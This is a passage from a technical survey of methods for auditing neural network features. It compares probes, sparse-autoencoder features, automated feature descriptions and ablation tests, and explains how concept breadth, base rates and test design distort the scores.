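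On 512 neurons of a model that recognises types of scene, this method's labels did about as well as human labels. For the strongest activations, the average IoU was 0.079, compared with 0.070 for human labels. Both figures are very low. An IoU of 0.079 corresponds to an F1 of about 0.15, so the winning formula was usually far from a match. For the weakest activations, the average IoU was higher, at about 0.21, but the labels were often defaults such as "building" or "person", which the search returns when nothing fits. An audit that reports only the winning label would not show how weak the match was or whether the label was a default.

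The two sets of labels also led to different names for many neurons. For the strongest activations, the explanations based on the two sets had only 56% of their concepts in common. In one case, the human labels led to "CD player" and the machine labels to "video player" for what was probably the same kind of object. A broader label such as "media player" would have covered both.

A broad label such as "bird" is correct for almost any neuron in a model that identifies bird species, but it gives very little information about the neuron. In a user study, one hundred people rated explanations of neurons in such a model. A segmentation model with a fixed vocabulary produced labels such as "bird" and "animal", which scored higher than the open-vocabulary labels on whether the named concepts appeared in the highlighted regions (3.83 against 3.32 out of 5), but much lower on relevance to the model's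 task (2.59 against 4.30).

### Probes and concept activation vectors

Network Dissection starts from a unit and looks for a matching concept. An auditor with a specific question has to start from the concept and look for a feature, which can produce a different match. For example, if a dictionary has no general punctuation feature, the best match for "punctuation" might be the comma feature, with an F1 of 0.74. An auditor who started from that feature would label it "comma", with an F1 of 0.98.

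Zhang and colleagues measured this disagreement in simulated data with overlapping concepts. They selected the best features for each concept, then searched for the concept that best fitted those features. When the features also covered another whole concept, the second search returned a different concept from the original at least 80% of the time. This happened less than 5% of the time for concepts that lay inside another concept's features. Auditors therefore most need to search in both directions when a concept is broad.

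A probe starts from the concept without requiring any features. The auditor records activations for cases with and without the label and trains a classifier on them. A linear probe learns a direction $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ and an offset $b$, and classifies a case as positive if

$$\boldsymbol{\theta}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b > 0.$$

Researchers also call the learned direction a concept activation vector, a term Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. A passage of text has one vector of activations per token, so the auditor has to combine these vectors or choose one. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) describes simple probes, which first reduce the passage to a single vector, and attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token.

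A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept. It doesn't show that the model has a single unit for it. Suppose a model represents commas, full stops and question marks by three separate directions $\mathbf{d}_1$, $\mathbf{d}_2$ and $\mathbf{d}_3$, all of length one and at right angles. A probe for punctuation can learn

$$\boldsymbol{\theta} = \mathbf{d}_1 + \mathbf{d}_2 + \mathbf{d}_3,$$

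which gives a score of 1 on each mark and 0 on tokens with none of the three directions. The probe is perfect, but it was the training labels that joined the three directions. Nothing in the model has to treat them as one thing.

A probe can also succeed by memorising its training examples. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 activations per token at each layer, and a linear probe with that many inputs can perfectly separate almost any 2,305 examples, even if their labels are random. Only the probe's performance on new examples is evidence about the model. Even if the probe does well on those, the model may never use the information, and it takes an intervention to show whether it does.

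When no feature matches a concept, a probe is also the simplest way to check whether the network represents the concept, since the dictionary may be missing a feature for it.

### SAE features compared with plain probes

If SAE features were close to the concepts that people care about, a classifier built on a few of them should do well, especially when labelled examples are scarce. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. For each task, they trained a linear classifier on the SAE features, usually 16 or 128, whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They compared these SAE probes with five kinds of classifier trained directly on the activations of Gemma-2-9B.

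They tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved results. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data, first without SAE probes among the options and then with them. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. It also brought no average gain when the training data had few examples, very unequal classes or wrong labels. On eight tasks where the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, for instance in language, the SAE probe often did worse than a plain probe.

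More recent SAEs have done little to change this. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports a new design that clearly beat older SAEs on another benchmark but was only marginally better on the same 113 datasets. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) repeated the comparison on artificial activations with known features. Plain probes had an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. Because the researchers generated the labels themselves, labelling errors can't explain this gap.

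The comparison somewhat favours the plain probe, which learns its direction from the labels, while an SAE has to find its features without them. An audit also needs more than accuracy. In a study of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) found the SAE probe less accurate but easier to interpret. Its weights were near zero except on a handful of features, which one could inspect, whereas the plain probe spread small weights over thousands of entries. Classifiers can also do well with a single feature. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), classifiers that each used one SAE feature averaged 89% accuracy on four text-classification datasets.

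A plain probe may be most useful in an audit as a baseline for judging features. If a probe for a hazardous topic has an F1 of 0.95 and the best single feature has 0.60, the model has information about the topic that no single feature in the dictionary fully captures. The auditor can then report the topic as present but should not describe that one feature as the model's representation of it.

Kantamneni and colleagues also found that dictionary size made little difference to SAE probes, while a higher L0 and more features per probe helped. Dictionary size probably matters little because a probe can add together the narrow features into which a larger dictionary splits a concept. How finely the concept is split does matter when an auditor has to name the features.

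### Counting the features that one concept needs

Between one feature and the whole dictionary, an auditor can look for the smallest group of features that identifies a concept. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, offers a rule for this, developed on the image generator SDXL-Turbo and 20 kinds of object, including bears, flames and towers. It works as follows:

1. Generate 25 images of the object and let a segmentation model outline it in each. Every patch of the image is now a labelled example, either inside or outside the outline.
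2. Rank the SAE's features by their share of the total feature strength on this object, minus their share on the other 19.
3. Train a classifier on the top $k$ features, for various $k$, and measure its accuracy on images kept out of training.
4. Choose the smallest $k$ that reaches 95% of the accuracy of a classifier trained on all 5,120 features.

In symbols,

$$k^{*} = \min\{\,k \le 64 : \text{acc}_k \ge 0.95\,\text{acc}_{\text{all}}\,\}.$$

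If $k^{*}=1$, the dictionary has a feature of roughly the right breadth. A larger count means that this particular dictionary spreads the concept over several features. Baker uses the rule to choose features for inserting objects into images or removing them, but does not report the counts.

The result also depends on scoring by accuracy. For example, a text of 10,000 tokens might contain 600 commas, 350 full stops and 50 question marks, and the dictionary might have a flawless feature for each of the three marks.

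| Features used | Accuracy for "punctuation" | F1 for "punctuation" |
|---|---|---|
| None (always answer "no") | 0.90 | 0 |
| Comma | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Comma and full stop | 0.995 | 0.97 |
| All three | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The comma feature alone satisfies the 95% rule, although it misses 40% of the punctuation marks. With F1 instead of accuracy, the rule selects two features but still omits question marks, because they are only 5% of the marks. The splitting test of Chanin and colleagues, with its threshold of 0.03, also stops at two. Any such rule drops the rarest kinds of a concept first. That hardly matters for punctuation, but in an audit for deception the rare kinds may be the serious ones. An auditor who cares about a particular kind should label it separately and check the selected features' recall on it.

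A count of 64 is ambiguous, because the rule returns 64 even when neither 64 features nor any smaller group reaches the target. The target itself can also be too low. It depends on a classifier trained on the whole SAE dictionary, and *The Signs Were Always There* warns that such a classifier is degenerate at the sizes it studied. If the classifier does badly on new images because it has too many inputs, the target drops and the rule returns too few features. A plain probe on the activations would be a safer way to set the target, and Baker already trains one for another step of the method.

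The count also doesn't show how the features combine. When features are narrower than the concept, the group should match an input if any one of them fires, as with the three punctuation marks. When they are broader, the group should require all of them to fire together. Zhang and colleagues found an example of broader features in an SAE trained on image embeddings. The best single feature for the tench, a freshwater fish, had an F1 of 0.45, and requiring five features to fire together raised it to 0.77. The precision and recall of the best single feature suggest which kind of group to try.

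### Base rates

Precision depends on how common the concept is in the sample. Suppose a feature fires on 98% of the passages about a hazardous topic and on 0.1% of all others. In a test set where half the passages concern the topic, its precision is 99.9%. In ordinary text where one passage in 10,000 does, its precision falls to 9%. Recall is 98% in both cases. The same feature therefore looks like an almost perfect match in the balanced test set but much broader than the topic in ordinary text. If an auditor reports the two firing rates separately, readers can work out the precision for any base rate.

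Accuracy is a worse measure, because a classifier can score well on a rare concept without detecting it. If a concept covers 5% of cases or fewer, a classifier that always answers "no" satisfies the 95% rule. The problem is probably mild for Baker's objects, which tend to fill a good part of the image, but it would be severe for most concepts in text.

Another popular score is the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Oikarinen and colleagues found that when a concept is rare, the AUC often fails to distinguish a perfect label from one that is too broad. The probes in *SynthSAEBench* had an average AUC of 0.9999, which leaves almost no room to distinguish a good match from a perfect one. Their average F1 of 0.974 still showed some errors.

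### Correlated concepts

A feature can match a concept's labels because it detects something that tends to occur with the concept. One task in Kantamneni and colleagues' study was to recognise texts containing the phrase "living room". Of the eight features that best separated these texts from the others, one responded to mentions of living rooms and another to objects and materials related to scientific experiments. A language model ranked the eight by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. On texts in a different language, a classifier using only the top-ranked feature did slightly better than one using all eight, which suggests that some of the others had detected coincidental patterns in the training texts.

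The choice of negative examples determines which correlations a test can expose. Baker's classifiers compare patches inside the outline of an object with patches outside it in the same images. This prevents a feature for forests from passing as a feature for bears. But a feature for animals in general could still separate a bear from its background. The ranking step only partly penalizes such a feature, because many of the other 19 objects are not animals.

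The remedy is to label cases where one concept is present without the other. For the "female nurses" feature discussed earlier, the auditor would need texts about male nurses and about women in other jobs. If the feature fires on neither, it detects the combination. If it fires on male nurses too, "nurse" is the better label and the report of bias was premature.

### Tuning on the test data

Any choice the auditor makes by looking at the labels can inflate the score, including the choice of feature. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets a user type in a concept and search published SAEs for matching features. For Gemma-2-2B, the tool covers 26 layers with 16,384 features each, or about 426,000 in all.

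Suppose an auditor tests all 426,000 features against 20 labelled passages. If each feature fired on a random half of the passages, regardless of the concept, eight or nine features would be expected to agree with at least 19 of the 20 labels. Real features fire much less often, so the exact number would differ, but the best of 426,000 scores is bound to look impressive. Choosing the firing threshold, the layer and the number of features by their scores inflates the result in the same way. Auditors should make all these choices on one set of labelled examples and report the score from another, as Kantamneni and colleagues did when they picked methods on validation data.

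Held-out test data can still mislead if they come from the same narrow pool as the original data. Zhang and colleagues looked at 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and, for each letter, found the most selective feature that fired on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with it. Only 5% of these features closely matched their letter, and most were broader. The feature for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", so it seemed to detect something like a "b" near the start. A rule for predicting when this feature fires scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 on the model's whole vocabulary was only 0.55.

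### A label set that fixes the answer

The search for the best label always returns something from the list, however poor the fit. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* describes a neuron that seemed to respond to shops and shop windows. The dataset had no label for either, so the search returned "trade name" and "brand". When the researchers added the missing concepts, the search returned those instead and the IoU rose. Adding an irrelevant concept would have done little harm, because the search would not have selected it.

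A label can score highly even when the list of concepts is wrong for the model. When the researchers explained neurons of the bird-recognition model using a dataset of ordinary scenes, one of the best-aligned labels was "pool table", with an IoU of 0.33. That is about four times the average that the open-vocabulary method achieved for the model's strongest activations with a list of suitable concepts. The neuron may well have responded to pool tables in those pictures, but that doesn't help explain what it does when the model processes images of birds.

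The list also limits how narrow a finding can be. If it contains "punctuation" but not "comma", the auditor will report the comma feature as "punctuation". The F1 of 0.74 might seem acceptable, and only the recall of 0.59 would give the auditor a reason to read the missed cases and add a narrower label.

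## Do written descriptions name features at the right breadth?

Most features in a dictionary match no concept that anyone has labelled, so auditors usually have a language model describe them. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this method in 2023 and used it to describe each neuron in GPT-2 XL. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Run a large amount of text through the network and record how strongly the feature fires on each token.
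2. Collect the passages on which it fires most strongly and mark the tokens responsible.
3. Show these passages to a language model (the explainer), which writes a short description of what they have in common.
4. Give a second model (the scorer) the description and some new text, and have it predict where the feature fires.
5. Compare these predictions with the feature's real activity.

Bills and colleagues had the scorer predict activation strengths and used the correlation with the real ones as the score, a method known as simulation, as Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) explain in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*. Newer scores set the scorer an easier task. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, use three of them:

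- **Detection:** the scorer sorts whole passages into those on which the feature fires and those on which it doesn't.
- **Fuzzing:** the scorer sees passages on which the feature fires, some with the right tokens marked and others with random ones, and has to tell which markings are correct.
- **Embedding:** a separate model turns the description and the passages into vectors. The score is high if the passages on which the feature fires are closer to the description than the others are.

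In a generation test, a language model instead writes new texts from the description, and the auditor checks whether they activate the feature. The dominance-aware score described earlier is another variant, in which the scorer orders passages by strength.

### Why a high score can hide the wrong breadth

The earlier sample of 10,000 tokens has 600 commas, 350 full stops and 50 question marks. A hypothetical feature fires on every comma and nothing else, and most strongly on the 60 commas inside numbers. A scorer is given equal numbers of firing and non-firing tokens and must tell them apart using a description, which it applies perfectly. The table shows how often it would be right with each description.

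| Firing tokens | Non-firing tokens | "Comma" | "Punctuation" | "Comma inside a number" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | Random | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Strongest only | Other punctuation | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| All strengths | Random | 100% | 98% | 55% |
| All strengths | Other punctuation | 100% | 50% | 55% |

When the test uses the strongest firings and random negatives, all three descriptions look excellent. Only about 4% of the random non-firing tokens are full stops or question marks, so "punctuation" rarely leads to a mistake. If the test contains ten random non-firing tokens, about two times in three none of them is a punctuation mark, and "punctuation" gets a perfect score.

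Near misses show that the broad description is too broad. These are cases that resemble the ones the feature fires on but where it does not fire, such as the other punctuation marks here. They don't show that "comma inside a number" is too narrow, because that description also correctly excludes full stops. Detecting that problem requires cases where the feature fires more weakly, such as the commas in ordinary sentences.

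The narrow description is also the one an explainer would probably write. If it is given only the passages that activate the feature most strongly, every comma in them is inside a number, so it has no evidence that the feature also fires on other commas. For one of their three explainers, Kim and colleagues therefore drew five passages from each quarter of the feature's range of activation strengths.

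### When one description fits many features

An accurate description can still be too broad to distinguish a feature from other features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 SAE features from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia 70M that experts had described by hand. The experts used 235 different descriptions, and 82% of the features shared theirs with at least one other. On average, a description left as much uncertainty about which feature it referred to as a choice among about seven features.

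The most common description, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features. The experts' notes show that many of these features differ. One fires in algebra, and others fire in scientific text or in several languages. An auditor who writes that the model uses "a plural noun feature" could mean any of the 101.

Some of this overlap is harmless, because those 101 features are spread over two models and 18 layers, and a report can distinguish many of them by naming the layer. But ten features described as "she" all come from the same place in one model. The descriptions come from a research project on the circuits behind particular behaviours, and many concern grammatical number, so a random sample of features might overlap less. McCann expects machine-written descriptions to overlap at least as much but did not test this.

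As a remedy, McCann proposes a score based on near misses. It compares each feature with the eight others that fire on the most similar sets of texts. For each of these neighbours, it uses four pairs of texts, each containing one text on which only the feature fires and one on which only the neighbour fires. The scorer should find that the feature's description fits the first text better. For a comma feature with a full-stop feature as its neighbour, the description "comma" would score close to 1 and "punctuation" about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. McCann estimates that the method takes roughly 32 times as much compute as a single detection score, and reports no trial of it.

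Under this score, the right breadth for a description depends on the dictionary. "Punctuation" might score well in a small dictionary with one feature for all punctuation marks, because no neighbouring feature would fire on similar tokens. It would fail in a larger dictionary with a separate feature for each mark. This dependence suits an auditor who has to tell features apart. Near misses chosen by the similarity of the texts themselves, a method McCann credits to Ma and colleagues, seem more suitable for an auditor who wants to compare findings across dictionaries.

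McCann also suggests dividing a feature's detection score by the number of features with the same description. This correction requires no new tests, but it counts only identical wording. If an explainer wrote "nouns in the plural" for one feature and "plural nouns" for another, the correction would not penalize the repetition.

Generation tests, which check whether texts written from a description activate the feature, can catch overly broad descriptions without negative examples. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives the example of a feature that Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, describes as web development instructions. Texts written from that description did not activate the feature, but texts written from a narrower one that mentioned the programming language Dart activated it strongly. Another feature was originally described as "third-person singular verbs", but it fired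 on the word "Hates" in film titles.

Checking whether texts written from a description activate the feature can miss descriptions that are too narrow or too broad. For a feature that activates on commas, "commas inside numbers" is too narrow, but it passes because every text written to match it activates the feature. An overly broad description like "punctuation" also tends to pass, since almost any text written to match it contains a comma. The test therefore works better for topics than for common tokens.

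Some researchers instead have a language model grade the breadth of a description. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instructs the model to award 3 points for a "useful but moderately broad explanation" and 1 for an "unusably broad label". The model is given only passages on which the feature fires, with no similar passages on which it doesn't fire for comparison. Whether "punctuation" counts as moderately or unusably broad is therefore left to the model's judgment.

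### Random controls and weaker firing

An explainer can often find something in common among the passages that activate a feature most strongly, even when the feature is meaningless. Researchers therefore compare SAEs with controls that contain no learned features. McCann cites one study in which SAEs trained on randomly initialised language models got similar description scores to SAEs trained on real ones, and another in which random baselines matched trained SAEs.

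Shen (2026) reports a more favourable result for *SAE-Audit*, a system that predicts the outcomes of clinical trials from their protocols. The system uses an SAE with 65,536 features on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. As controls, Shen used the layer's 4,096 neurons and a dictionary of 65,536 random directions. For each token, Shen counted only the 24 strongest SAE features, the 24 strongest random directions and the two strongest neurons as active.

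Shen made one comparison without using descriptions. Experts had annotated the eligibility criteria of 1,000 trials with 167 attributes, such as pregnancy or alcohol abuse. For each attribute, Shen chose the best single feature on half of the trials and computed its F1 on the other half.

The other comparison tested feature names. Shen trained a sparse probe to predict whether a trial would be completed, and it selected 162 SAE features. A language model named each feature after seeing six passages where the feature was most active and six where it was inactive. A second model, given only the name, then sorted ten active and ten inactive passages from other trials. A name passed if the sorting reached a Matthews correlation of 0.7, which allows at most three errors. The measure is 1 for perfect sorting and 0 for guessing. Shen did the same for a probe that predicts the number of participants.

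| | SAE features | Random directions | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes with F1 above 0.5 (of 167) | 58 | 19 | 5 |
| Attributes with F1 above 0.7 (of 167) | 28 | 4 | 0 |
| Trial completion: names that pass the standard test | 46% | 20% | 25% |
| Trial completion: names that pass the harder test | 25% | 4% | 7% |
| Number of participants: names that pass the standard test | 38% | 16% | 18% |
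| Number of participants: names that pass the harder test | 16% | 7% | 7% |

SAE features did better in every comparison, although the harder test for the number of participants included only 28 neurons, and the difference between SAE features and neurons on that test was not statistically significant. A fifth of the random directions used as controls received a name that passed the standard test, so passing it is weak evidence that a feature represents the named concept. No single SAE feature had an F1 above 0.5 for 109 of the 167 attributes.

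The harder test changes only the active passages. The standard test uses those on which the feature fires most strongly, while Shen drew those for the harder test evenly from weak to strong activation. This corresponds to moving from the first row of the comma table to the third, so it can expose names that are too narrow. The harder test adds no near misses, so a name that is too broad could pass both tests.

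About half of the SAE names that passed the standard test for trial completion would therefore fail if weaker firings counted. The name may describe only part of what the feature responds to, in which case a broader name would fit, or the weak firings may be noise that no name would fit. Shen's results don't show which explanation is right. An auditor could try a broader name on the same passages and, if that fails too, report the activation strength above which the original name holds.

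Weak or noisy firing can make a report misleading, as in one of Shen's examples. SAE-Audit partly attributed its prediction for a rectal cancer study to a feature named "listing specific cancer subtypes or anatomical sites". Within the study's protocol, the feature was most active on the line "Limited legal capacity or legal incapacity". The protocol also mentioned the cancer's type and site, so a reader who saw only the feature's name would have found the explanation convincing.

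That name had passed an earlier test, as had names for all 162 SAE features. To build the system's vocabulary, Shen named 11,082 features and kept the 1,772 whose names reached the same threshold on 12 passages. More than half of these names (1,004) had two errors, the most the threshold allowed. The explainer had also proposed two names per feature, and Shen used the same 12 passages both to choose the better name and to score it. When Shen named the 162 features again and tested the new names on fresh text, only 46% passed, so much of the earlier success was probably luck.

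The earlier selection also makes the comparison with the controls less even, because the SAE features had already passed a naming test and Shen selected the neurons and random directions without one. The comparison on the 167 attributes avoids this problem. The SAE still detected 53 attributes with an F1 above 0.5 when Shen restricted it to its 11,082 named features.

### Several descriptions for one feature

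If a feature responds to several unrelated patterns, a single description will either be too narrow, covering only one of them, or so broad that it covers much else. PRISM, a method by Kopf and colleagues, produces five descriptions instead. It collects 1,000 passages from the top 1% of the feature's activation range, groups them by meaning into five clusters, and has a language model describe the 20 passages in each cluster that activate the feature most strongly. A lower average similarity among the five descriptions indicates that the feature responds to more varied patterns.

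PRISM gives each feature five descriptions, a number fixed in advance. For one neuron in GPT-2 XL that OpenAI had listed as possibly responding to a single concept, the descriptions included quantities and indefinite articles. For an SAE feature in Gemma, all five concerned time in different contexts. PRISM splits a feature like this one even when a single word would describe it, and the auditor then has to merge the descriptions. When Kopf and colleagues allowed more clusters, the best description of each feature improved but the average one got worse.

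They scored each description with a generation test. A language model wrote ten texts based on the description, and the score was the AUC, which here is the probability that the feature was more active on one of these texts than on a random text.

| Features | Earlier method, one description | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
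| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 small, SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma, SAE features | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The column for the best of five overstates the improvement, because Kopf and colleagues picked the best description by the same score they report. If five descriptions had nothing to do with a feature, their scores on only ten texts each would vary by chance around 0.5, and the best of the five would average about 0.61. The results for SAE features are not clearly above this, but those for neurons are, so at least one of the five descriptions of a neuron usually captured something real. The average description was no better than the earlier method's single one for the neurons of GPT-2 XL and worse for the other three sets.

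The low scores for SAE features may be partly due to the formula, which, as written, counts a tie as a failure. An SAE feature that does not activate on either text produces a tie. Even so, an auditor should not assume that five descriptions are more accurate than one. They are most useful as a warning when they disagree.

PRISM also largely fails to solve the problem of weaker firing, because all its passages come from the top 1%. When Kopf and colleagues looked at different ranges of activation strength, the descriptions were about as good as before for the top quarter and worse for the rest.

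### Splits without a clear boundary

An auditor can find some errors of breadth only by comparing two features. Kim and colleagues tried out DECODE, a tool for finding such errors, on an SAE with 16,384 features for Gemma-2-9B. One feature fired on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". Another fired only on "state". Each description seemed accurate by itself, but comparing the features showed that the first covered every "sta" word except "state". Kim and colleagues call this incoherent splitting, meaning that the boundary between two features is arbitrary and doesn't separate two concepts. Feature absorption, described earlier, can cause it.

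The accurate description of the feature is "words that begin with 'sta', except 'state'", which is awkward but lets the reader know about the exception. A detection test with random negatives would almost never reveal that exception, because few random passages contain "state". If the negatives included "state", the broader description "words that begin with 'sta'" would fail.

In DECODE, a user sees pairs of features whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.4, along with passages on which each feature fires. The user marks some pairs as coherent or incoherent, and a classifier trained on these judgments labels the rest. Later stages sort the remaining features into those with a good description, those whose description misses a pattern, and those that fire on passages with nothing in common.

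Three experts each spent about two hours on the task. They and their classifiers found incoherent splitting in 57, 18 and 42 features, well under 1% of the dictionary. The true number is probably higher, because when Kim and colleagues compared the results with more careful labels for 233 features, each expert's session had found only 23% to 44% of the incoherent splits among them. The similarity threshold may also exclude some cases, since a feature that absorbs part of another can point in a quite different direction, as the "short" feature did in the first-letter experiments.

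The experts judged that 45% to 51% of features had good descriptions and that 43% to 46% fired on passages with no common pattern. These percentages are rough because classifiers supplied most of the labels, which agreed poorly with the careful labels. The careful labels are also uncertain because they came from a language model and one of the researchers.

Still, the comparison shows a weakness of the automatic scores. When Kim and colleagues replaced the experts' judgment with fixed thresholds, including one on the average description score, the procedure accepted as well described 58% of the features that had no common pattern. It recognised only 10% of them correctly, whereas the experts recognised 67% to 87% across their sessions. All three scores used random negatives, and a vague description of a noisy feature can apparently do well enough on such tests to enter an audit report.

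### Descriptions that an agent revises by experiment

A fixed set of passages may contain no near misses, but an agent (a language model that can run tools and act on the results) can write them. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built an agent that starts from an ordinary description of a feature and tries to improve it. For each candidate description, the agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar prompts that should not, then runs them through the model. It scores the candidate on seven measures, looks at the failures and proposes a revision.

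An agent testing the description "punctuation" for a feature that activates only on commas could write pairs of sentences that are identical except that one has a comma where the other has a semicolon. The feature would not activate on the semicolons, so the agent would narrow the description to "commas".

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando let the agent revise descriptions of features in the Gemma-2 models up to four times and counted how often any revision ranked above the original.

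| Model that wrote the descriptions | Features | Original ranked first | A revision ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 37% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 21% | 79% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 17% | 83% |

They interpret this as a consistent improvement, but each original is compared with up to four revisions. If all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would rank first for 80% of features. With Gemini and Claude, revisions ranked first at close to that rate. With GPT-4o mini, the original ranked first nearly twice as often as expected by chance, which suggests that the typical revision was worse. A fairer test would compare only the final revision with the original, on prompts that weren't used to produce either.

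The measures may also favour narrow descriptions. The agent writes the positive prompts from the description, so if the description is narrow, all 12 prompts can activate the feature strongly without testing the activations that the description leaves out. To test those, the agent would also need passages drawn from the feature's full range of activation strengths, as in Shen's harder test.

Individual cases are more encouraging. For one feature, the original description was "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". All four revisions added that the text was informal French, and all four ranked above the original. But every revision also kept the reference to technology or troubleshooting, so we can't tell from the ranking whether that part belongs. Testing the feature on informal French about cooking would show whether it does.

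## Does the reported concept account for the model's behaviour?

An auditor can know exactly where a feature fires without knowing what it does. Later layers may not use the feature, or may use it for something its description doesn't suggest. To claim that a model refuses a request because it represents the request as dangerous, an auditor has to show that changing this representation changes the refusal.

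### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

To test such a claim, auditors change a feature while the model runs and compare the output with the ordinary one. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) uses three such interventions. Zero-ablation sets a feature's strength to zero, mean-ablation sets it to the feature's average on the task, and steering adds a fixed amount of the feature's direction. All three keep the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so nothing changes except the chosen feature. For a set $S$ of features, zero-ablation amounts to

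$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{x} - \sum_{i\in S} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

Barez and colleagues define three scores for the results. Let $M$ be the model's average performance on some behaviour. Then

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{without } S}}{M_{\text{normal}}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M_{\text{only } S}}{M_{\text{normal}}},$$

where "only $S$" means that the auditor replaces everything outside $S$ with reference values, such as averages. Specificity compares the effect on the target behaviour with the effects on other behaviours:

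$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|\Delta_{\text{target}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{target}}| + \sum_{\text{controls}} |\Delta_{\text{control}}|},$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in performance that the intervention causes.

Suppose a language model capitalises the next word after 90% of sentence endings, and the auditor has found a feature for "end of sentence". The rate drops to 30% when the feature is removed and is 54% when only the feature is kept. The necessity is $1 - 30/90 = 0.67$ and the sufficiency is $54/90 = 0.60$. If removing the feature also lowers the model's performance at closing brackets by 20 percentage points and doesn't affect its spelling, the specificity is $60/(60+20+0) = 0.75$.

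These scores are only as informative as the comparisons behind them. An auditor who chose only spelling and arithmetic as controls would get a specificity of 1 for this feature, just as random negatives make a broad description look accurate. Useful controls are behaviours close to the target, such as those that depend on other punctuation. Necessity also needs a reference point, because a model that has lost all relevant information still guesses right on half of yes-or-no questions, so its necessity score can't rise much above 0.5. Removing anything large from the activations also does some damage, so Barez and colleagues recommend removing the same number of random components as a control.

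A strict test of sufficiency keeps one feature and replaces everything else in the model, which is rarely practical because the model can then hardly write a sentence. Auditors usually add the feature on inputs where the concept is absent instead, and check whether the behaviour appears. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this may bypass the earlier computation that would normally produce the feature. The result then shows what the feature can cause, which may differ from what it causes in ordinary use.

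Perfect scores are unusual even for whole circuits, the groups of connected components that researchers think produce a behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and it typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in the behaviour.

### Removing one feature or the whole group

The level of detail affects these scores, so one experiment can support a strong claim about a narrow concept but only a weak claim about a broad one. In the earlier sample of 10,000 tokens with 350 full stops and 50 question marks, suppose that all 400 marks end sentences, that the model always capitalises the next word, and that the dictionary has a separate feature for each type of mark. Removing the question-mark feature then stops the capitals after the 50 question marks and nowhere else. The feature's necessity is 1 for capitals after question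 marks, but only $50/400 = 0.125$ for capitals at the start of sentences.

Here each feature covers its own cases. When several features instead carry the same information on the same token, removing one may have no effect. Suppose three features each contribute one unit to some quantity, and a later layer acts whenever the total is at least one. Only removing all three stops the behaviour. Someone who tested the features one at a time would find a necessity of 0 for each and might report that the model doesn't use the concept.

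*Many Are My Names* (2026), which studies the features behind a chatbot's personas, reports that removing a single feature rarely changed a behaviour that the researchers knew it was tied to. They switched to steering, because strengthening one of several features that carry a behaviour can bring it out even while the others remain. To guard against lucky results, they counted an effect only if it appeared both when the model always chose its most likely next token and when it sampled at random.

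*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) gave models tasks to learn from examples in the prompt, then removed a group of features associated with each task at the last token of the prompt. On one task, removing nine features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing random groups of nine that fired about as often and as strongly left it at 93.6% on average. The drop from removing task features ranged from 4 to 82 percentage points across combinations of SAE and task, so removing a group doesn't guarantee a large effect.

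*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports a case where removing even a group of features had little effect on accuracy. GPT-2 small can complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. In one layer, the researchers found features that each favour a particular name. Removing one lowered the model's preference for that name by 0.67 logits on average, which roughly halves the odds of the right name against the wrong one, and had essentially no effect on prompts about other names. Yet with fifteen of these features removed at once, the model still answered 98% of the prompts correctly. The researchers conclude that the features contribute to the answer but aren't necessary, because the network has other routes to it. Accuracy also misses some of the contribution, since it changes only when the wrong name overtakes the right one.

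An auditor who wants to remove a group of features has to decide which ones belong to it. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features with the highest statistical association with a behaviour were not the best set for steering. Features whose directions resembled that of a probe for the behaviour steered about as well as each other, so it can help to include the neighbours into which a concept has split. An auditor who grouped features by their descriptions could easily miss some members, because they may look unrelated in the text. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes how an SAE could divide a single direction for colour among features that also require, say, gendered language or a certain grammatical role.

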